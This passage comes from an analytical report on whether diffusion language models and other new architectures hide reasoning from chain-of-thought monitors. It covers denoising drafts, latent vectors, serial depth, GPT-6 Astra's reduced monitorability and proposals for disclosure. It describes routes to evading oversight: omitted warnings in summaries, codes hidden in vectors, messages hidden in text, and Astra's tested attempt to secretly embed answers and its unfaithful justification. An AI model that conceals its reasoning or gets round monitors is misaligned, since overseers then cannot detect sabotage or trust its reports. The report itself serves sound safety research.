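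Diffusion makes better use of limited data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that an autoregressive model gains little from training on the same text after about four passes, while a masked diffusion model continues to benefit for up to about 100. Each pass blanks out different words, so the model has new predictions to learn from. This could make diffusion attractive to a lab with plenty of compute that is running out of good text.

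Commercial results suggest that diffusion models improve with size. Inception reports that Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, its first model, and scores about three times as high on standard benchmarks. It concludes that the scaling laws for autoregressive models also hold for diffusion models.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because Inception probably changed its data and training methods along with the model's size, so the improvement can't all be credited to scale. Comparing two Mercury models also can't show how much compute an autoregressive model would have needed to do as well. Inception hasn't disclosed Mercury 3's size, and Hiner suspects it is small compared with frontier models. If so, its performance is more impressive but provides less evidence about what happens at frontier scale.

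### Where a weaker model could still matter

Even a model well behind the frontier can be useful if it is fast enough. A search tool or coding agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one request, so short delays add up. Inception's customers use Mercury in such tools, and also for tutoring and phone agents. Inception says use of its models grew more than tenfold between the releases of Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5.

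Many of these jobs are too simple for hidden planning to be a serious concern. Rewriting a search query, for example, offers little reason or opportunity for deception. But some diffusion models work as subagents, which handle parts of a task for a stronger model, and their mistakes can affect what that model does.

For example, the software company Augment Code uses Mercury for context compaction, condensing the record of a long coding session so that an agent can continue working. Switching to Mercury cut the time this takes from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. If the summary left out a warning that some tests had been disabled, the main agent might continue without knowing, and a monitor that read only the main agent's reasoning would find nothing wrong. An autoregressive summarizer could make the same omission, but with a diffusion model the warning could also have appeared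 in an earlier draft that was lost.

These uses also tend to involve short outputs, such as a routing decision, a tool call or a spoken reply. Each could easily fit on one canvas, but the monitoring tests on DiffusionGemma covered much longer responses.

Diffusion models have also started to contribute to AI development. Inception told Hiner that swarms of Mercury 3 agents made the model 16% faster, on top of the improvements by its staff. A subtle mistake or act of sabotage in this kind of work could affect later models, so Mercury 3's reasoning is worth checking there even if it leads no benchmark.

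Hybrid systems could bring diffusion into much stronger models without fully converting them. Their effect on legibility depends on what the diffusion part does. In speculative decoding, a diffusion model can draft tokens while an autoregressive model checks which to keep. If the checking is strict, the final text has the same probability distribution as text written by the autoregressive model alone, so its chain of thought should be no harder to monitor.

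A model like DiffusionGemma could instead switch between diffusion and writing one token at a time. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* suggests choosing the mode based on how difficult a request is and how quickly the user needs an answer. A developer concerned about legibility could have the model reason one token at a time and use diffusion only for the final answer, which would also preserve more of its accuracy on hard problems. But this would give up most of the gain in speed, because most of the text is reasoning. DiffusionGemma writes 4,001 tokens on average when it reasons first and 829 when it doesn't.

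## Which developments would change the assessment?

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, which has a small canvas and passes on vectors built from ordinary words. A developer could change either feature in its next model or put more training pressure on that model's drafts. Autoregressive models are changing too, and some designs under study would hide far more reasoning than DiffusionGemma can.

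### Canvases that hold a whole chain of thought

DiffusionGemma writes about 4,000 tokens per answer when it reasons. These fill about 16 canvases, and the model can't revise a canvas after finishing it. A 4,096-token canvas would hold the whole answer, so the model could rewrite its first line of reasoning after settling on its conclusion.

The effect on opaque serial depth depends on how many denoising steps the larger canvas needs. With 16 steps, the depth would hardly change. If the number of steps grew to 256, in proportion to the canvas, and the vectors count as unreadable, the earlier estimates imply a depth of about 3.2 million, or 150 times Gemma 4's.

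There is little evidence about what large canvases do in practice. Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA mostly stopped settling on its answer early when given a canvas of 1,024 positions, so a larger canvas doesn't always mean more rationalization. Large canvases also use up the spare computing power that makes diffusion fast for a single user. One canvas of 4,096 tokens has as many positions to process as 16 users' canvases of 256 tokens each, so a developer would gain speed only if the model could finish the larger canvas in far fewer steps per token.

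The assessment could change with a general-purpose model whose canvas is longer than its typical chain of thought. If a monitor caught noticeably less from that model's finished text than from its saved canvases, users would have lost some of the legibility that DiffusionGemma's small canvas currently protects.

### Rewarding the whole denoising process

Reinforcement learning on final answers does not reward a model for keeping its drafts readable. The clearest example of this training in diffusion models is Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought (DCoLT), which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied to LLaDA and a smaller model, SEDD, in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*.

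DCoLT treats every denoising step as an action. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks only whether each final answer is correct. Each attempt then gets a score, called its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one attempt out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes every step of the correct attempt more likely, including any step that produced a confusing draft. The method does not constrain the intermediate canvases. Huang and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets the model explore ideas before it has grammatical sentences.

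For LLaDA, DCoLT also trains the order in which the model fills blanks. A small added module gives each blank i a score hᵢ, and the chance of filling blank i first is exp(hᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(h) over all the blanks. With three blanks scored 2, 1 and 0, the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The results give developers a reason to try this. DCoLT raised LLaDA's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points on GSM8K and by 19.5 on HumanEval, a coding test. On small sudokus, SEDD reached 96.2% with DCoLT, which places no requirements on the intermediate steps, compared with 79.4% after training to imitate readable step-by-step solutions. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained by reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought, got 74.6%.

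It's less clear that DCoLT made anything harder to read, since Huang and colleagues didn't measure legibility. LLaDA's filled positions stay fixed, so any garbling would show up in the finished text. Huang and colleagues found that the trained model worked from easy parts to hard ones. Experiments by Yeom and colleagues suggest that early answers cause mistakes. If so, rewarding correct answers could teach a model to leave the answer until later, which would make its text a better guide to how it reached the answer.

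The same training seems riskier for a model that can overwrite its tokens. Its drafts could become less like ordinary language while the finished text stayed neat, especially if the developer also rewarded neat answers. To detect this, a developer could grade saved drafts for legibility throughout training and compare them with the chains of thought of an autoregressive model trained on the same problems. The developer could also replace words in the drafts with synonyms. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model was using some words in senses other than their ordinary ones.

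### Adding vectors to a token-only model

The token bottleneck in LLaDA and Dream depends partly on the sampler, which someone can replace without retraining the model. *Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) does this to keep the guesses that ordinary sampling throws away. It fills each blank with a mixture:

vector = (1 − α) × embedding(blank) + α × (weighted average of the likeliest tokens' embeddings).

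The share α is larger when the model is more certain:

α = r × (1 − H / log V),

where H is the entropy of the guess, V is the size of the vocabulary and r is a limit that the developer sets. Suppose r is 0.2, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the model is split 70–30 between "forty-eight" and "sixteen". Then α is about 0.19, and the mixture is 81% blank, 13% "forty-eight" and 6% "sixteen".

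In its first phase, the method refines these mixtures without choosing any tokens, until the predictions almost stop changing. A developer who saved only the canvases from this phase would see only blanks. In the second phase, the model commits to its most confident tokens and keeps the other positions as mixtures. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on GSM8K, 3.8 on MATH-500 and 6.3 on HumanEval, and generation was up to 10.6 times faster.

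These mixtures are probably easy to read for now, for two reasons. They contain only the most likely tokens, much like DiffusionGemma's vectors after Engels and colleagues filtered them, and neither LLaDA nor Dream had training that could teach it to hide a code in the mixtures. Reinforcement learning with this sampler switched on would remove the second reason.

Other hybrids build the vectors in during training. Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* describes three that appeared within a few months of one another in 2025. One of them, CADD, adds continuous vectors to masked diffusion so that information disappears more gradually as the text is corrupted. Sheffield and colleagues group CADD with DiffusionGemma as having high depth. The filtering test would give an early warning for any of these models. If keeping only a few likely tokens in each vector began to lower benchmark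 scores, the model would be relying on something that isn't visible in the words.

### The return of continuous diffusion

Continuous diffusion is less legible than token-based diffusion because its canvas contains no tokens until the end. Several papers from 2026 argue that it now performs about as well. Much of the new work uses flow maps, which are networks trained to produce the result of many small denoising steps in a single step.

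Flow maps leave fewer intermediate states to inspect, but also less room for a long hidden calculation. A continuous model that finishes a canvas in four steps has an unreadable chain of four forward passes, compared with the 12 to 16 that DiffusionGemma usually takes. Since developers seem to have returned to continuous diffusion mainly because it can work in few steps, the models that become popular may do less hidden sequential computation than their lack of intermediate tokens suggests.

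How readable the states are depends on what the vectors represent. Some continuous models use one vector per token and predict a probability for every word at each step, so a developer could log those predictions and test them as Engels and colleagues did. Others use vectors that also depend on the surrounding text, and researchers are trying to represent a whole sentence or paragraph with a single vector. Looking up the nearest word wouldn't reveal much about a vector that represents a paragraph.

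It is too early to tell which kind of diffusion language model will become dominant. Dieleman sees no agreement on how to build them and warns that the field's evaluations are weak, partly because developers can tune these models to produce better but less varied text. A continuous model that matched DiffusionGemma at a similar size would be much stronger evidence for the continuous approach than another good result on a small model. Such a model would be more worrying if its vectors represented sentences.

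Continuous states also make it easier to train through several steps at once, passing gradients (the corrections that training calculates) from a later step back into the vectors of an earlier one. Sheffield and colleagues rule out this kind of training for readable states. DCoLT instead calculates a separate gradient for each step and adds these up, so the reward is the only link between steps.

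Dieleman notes that models with few steps can be fine-tuned on rewards in ways that were difficult for earlier diffusion models. The main question is whether gradients cross from one denoising step to another during training, which a developer could answer in its training recipe. If they do, tests on models trained one step at a time would no longer be very reassuring.

### Other ways to hide reasoning

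Diffusion and looped transformers are two of several designs that let a model reason for longer without writing. COCONUT, from Meta, feeds the vector from the last layer back into the first layer in place of a written token, so the model can take many reasoning steps without producing text.

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, introduced in August, keeps writing tokens but passes the last layer's vector along with each one. The next input is

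(W₁ h) ⊙ σ(W₂ e),

where h is the vector from the previous position, e is the embedding of the token just written, W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of numbers, and ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry. The function σ turns each entry of the token's part into a number between 0 and 1. The token therefore controls how much of each entry in the vector gets through.

The table compares these designs, assuming a 4,000-token chain of thought for each except COCONUT, which takes 1,000 steps without text. Vectors count as unreadable.

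| Design | What carries hidden reasoning forward | Longest unreadable chain, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | Nothing | 1 |
| LLaDA with its usual sampler | Nothing | 1 |
| Transformer that loops all its layers four times | Vectors, until the next token | 4 |
| DiffusionGemma | Vectors, until the canvas is finished | Usually 12 to 16, at most 48 |
| COCONUT | Vectors, until it starts writing text | 1,000 |
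| Full-bandwidth transformer | Vectors, through the whole response | 4,000 |

Wang and colleagues point out that their design doesn't increase the total number of steps needed to write a text, because an ordinary model's later tokens also depend on its earlier ones. But the full-bandwidth transformer adds a route that carries information back to the bottom layer without turning it into text. It passes this information on as a raw vector instead of a mixture of word embeddings like DiffusionGemma's.

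The largest models tested have only 1 billion parameters, but the results would interest a developer. The models match or come close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Producing each token takes less than 1% more computation, and about three-quarters of the training can be completely ordinary, so a developer could start from an existing model. The models also often write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they keep some intermediate results in the vectors. The training sends gradients from later passes into the vectors of earlier ones.

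Researchers are trying many versions of this idea. *T²MLR* (2026), for example, returns a vector from a middle layer instead of the last one. If a leading laboratory adopted such a design, its autoregressive models could become much less legible than DiffusionGemma. Looped transformers are a milder change as long as they use few loops. However, Sheffield and colleagues point to a variant in which layers at different depths share their stored keys and values. In that variant, the unreadable chain would grow with every token.

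### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

A leading autoregressive model has already become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. Most of the drop comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When the two models' chains are equally long, the gap largely closes on several tests but remains on two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifts Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra gives a separate justification in its reasoning.

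Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes while it thinks. OpenAI gave the models instructions for how to write their reasoning, such as alternating between upper and lower case. When the reasoning ran 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

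The UK AI Security Institute measured the hardest math problems each model could solve without a chain of thought, by how long they take a person. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve math problems that need 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of reasoning while secretly putting the answers into a coding task, a monitor that could see everything always caught it. So the argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard enough problems still holds, but the problems have to be harder for Astra than for Sol.

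One possible explanation is greater depth. Fortune (2026) repeated a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping, to save computing power. Jakub Pachocki said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the same statement, he called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

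Pachocki's figure doesn't rule out a jump in depth, because the models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), Arike, who studies hidden reasoning in language models, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. Arike cites a finding that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, Astra's 8.6-fold improvement over Sol would take about 2.3 times as many layers. That fits Sheffield and colleagues' estimate, but Arike isn't very confident in the 1.3 figure and expects loops to help less than extra layers.

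The cause is not publicly known. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the rise in controllability, but it doesn't explain why Astra can do so much more without writing. The company is still investigating.

Astra matters to this assessment mainly because it lowers the baseline of legibility against which diffusion models are compared. If OpenAI reversed the decline in legibility in its next model, the same diffusion model would look worse by comparison.

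Ryan Greenblatt was also concerned that OpenAI might be able to increase Astra's number of loops later with little effort. DiffusionGemma already has a similar setting, its limit on denoising steps, and the researchers who repeated the vector experiments doubled it.

### Why a leading laboratory might adopt diffusion

Whether this matters at the frontier depends on what laboratories choose to build. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) gives six arguments for and seven against a shift to "neuralese", meaning reasoning in long chains of computation that never become text. Arike sets the threshold at 10,000 serial operations and counts about five per layer. By that count, a 50-layer diffusion model with unreadable vectors would reach 4,000 operations in 16 steps and 12,000 in 48. DiffusionGemma's design is therefore close to the threshold, and a larger canvas that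 needed more steps could take it well past.

Several of the arguments against neuralese hardly apply to diffusion:

- Neuralese models can't easily learn from the huge supply of human text, because it contains no examples of reasoning in vectors. Diffusion models train on ordinary text and produce it.
- Passing vectors from token to token makes training slow, because the model can't process all the tokens at once. A diffusion model can, since training normally covers one denoising step at a time.
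- Greater depth means that each training example takes longer, so a model gets through fewer of them in a training run of fixed length. Training one step at a time avoids this too.
- When Arike was writing, nobody had made neuralese work at scale. DiffusionGemma and Mercury 3 are useful products, although neither is at the frontier.

Training through several denoising steps is the training most likely to make vectors unreadable, but it would bring back the second and third problems, so developers have a practical reason to avoid it.

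Arike also argues against neuralese on the grounds that readable reasoning has commercial value. Developers and customers use it to find out why a model failed, and developers also use it to detect misuse. Both this argument and the safety argument are weaker against diffusion, because the finished chain of thought still looks normal. A laboratory that would refuse to remove the chain of thought might accept one that leaves out some drafts, particularly if nobody had measured the loss. Arike doubts that laboratories would keep visible reasoning for long anyway if neuralese models were much more capable.

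Arike's strongest argument for neuralese is that writing a token discards most of the information in the vectors behind it. *Latent Refinement Decoding* keeps guesses that would otherwise be discarded for the same reason, so the argument supports hybrids more than token-only diffusion. The related argument that neuralese is more powerful in the limit also depends on vectors, since basic masked diffusion still has to write its intermediate results on the canvas.

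Arike also argues that recurrent models become more attractive as laboratories spend more on reinforcement learning, because the models' disadvantages in pretraining then matter less. The same could be true of diffusion, since reinforcement learning requires models to generate a great many answers and faster generation would help. But laboratories can generate those answers in large batches, and DiffusionGemma's speed advantage disappears at about 32 simultaneous requests.

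The remaining arguments are mostly inconclusive. Active research makes a breakthrough more likely, but this is as true of recurrent models as of diffusion. It may be easier for training to build good reasoning into a network's weights than to route it through written steps, but this applies to hidden computation in general. The comparison with human thought supports both sides. Some people report thinking without words, and Huang and colleagues compare DCoLT to the way ideas come to people before sentences do. But words may help thinkers catch errors because they are distinct units. *Latent Refinement Decoding* gives this some support, since its mixtures converged slowly in the later stages until the model started committing to tokens.

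Judging by Arike's arguments, laboratories face fewer obstacles to adopting diffusion than to adopting other kinds of hidden reasoning. The main obstacle is that diffusion models do worse on hard problems. Frontier laboratories would be much more likely to adopt diffusion if a large model were converted to it, lost only a point or two on competition math, and still ran faster when serving many users.

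### What would make diffusion easier to oversee

A developer could choose to pass only tokens between denoising steps. Judging by the gains from *Latent Refinement Decoding* on LLaDA and Dream, this restriction might lower scores by roughly three points on GSM8K and six on HumanEval, and make generation somewhat slower. DiffusionGemma might lose less, since it did well with one token per vector when it had more denoising steps. A strong commercial model that kept this restriction through heavy reinforcement learning would be good evidence that developers can tolerate the losses.

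Saving the intermediate states would help most in models that can revise tokens during generation. These records take up little storage, so their usefulness depends mainly on whether companies that host diffusion models give them to their monitors and to outside researchers. If monitors then caught more misconduct, that would strengthen the case that diffusion can be easier to oversee than ordinary generation, at least for the developer.

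Where vectors pass between steps, tools that translate them into text could make up some of the loss. One such tool is a natural language autoencoder, a copy of a model that learns to describe the model's internal vectors in words, well enough that the vectors can be reconstructed from the description. Sheffield and colleagues warn that heavy training for accurate reconstruction could turn the descriptions into a code that only looks like English, so they would still count a model as deep if it passed its vectors through such descriptions between steps. A convincing demonstration would be to train a diffusion model to keep a secret plan in its vectors, then use the tool to reveal the plan to people who didn't know it.

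Reporting by AI companies would show outsiders whether any of these changes had happened. Redwood Research has separately proposed that companies disclose how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure of depth partly for such disclosures. A company with a secret architecture could report its depth as a multiple of a public model's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure, but a company could also report the greatest depth it could easily reach. The researchers want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on a deep model's outputs, because the shallow model might learn skills such as hiding messages in its text.

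For an ordinary transformer, they estimate the depth as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector and S is the length of the text, with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 50 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 262,144 tokens has a depth of 50 × (48 + 18 + 17) = 4,150. No open-weight reasoning model they examined exceeds 17,000. A diffusion model of the same size with unreadable vectors would pass that after five denoising steps, so a report would make the change obvious.

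A report of low depth would be less informative. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked circuit complexity experts about this, says their shared view so far is that a depth limit helps much only if it is very low. LLaDA would also have the same reported depth on a canvas of 100 tokens as on one of 10,000, apart from a small allowance for the longer text. A useful report on a diffusion model would also give the canvas size, the maximum number of steps and what information passes between steps.

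Companies could publish monitorability scores alongside these figures. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends standard tests with results in model cards. OpenAI's report on Astra shows why both kinds of disclosure are useful. The tests revealed a large drop in monitorability that outsiders couldn't have inferred from Pachocki's figure for depth, but they can't tell whether extra depth contributed to the drop without more detail about the architecture.
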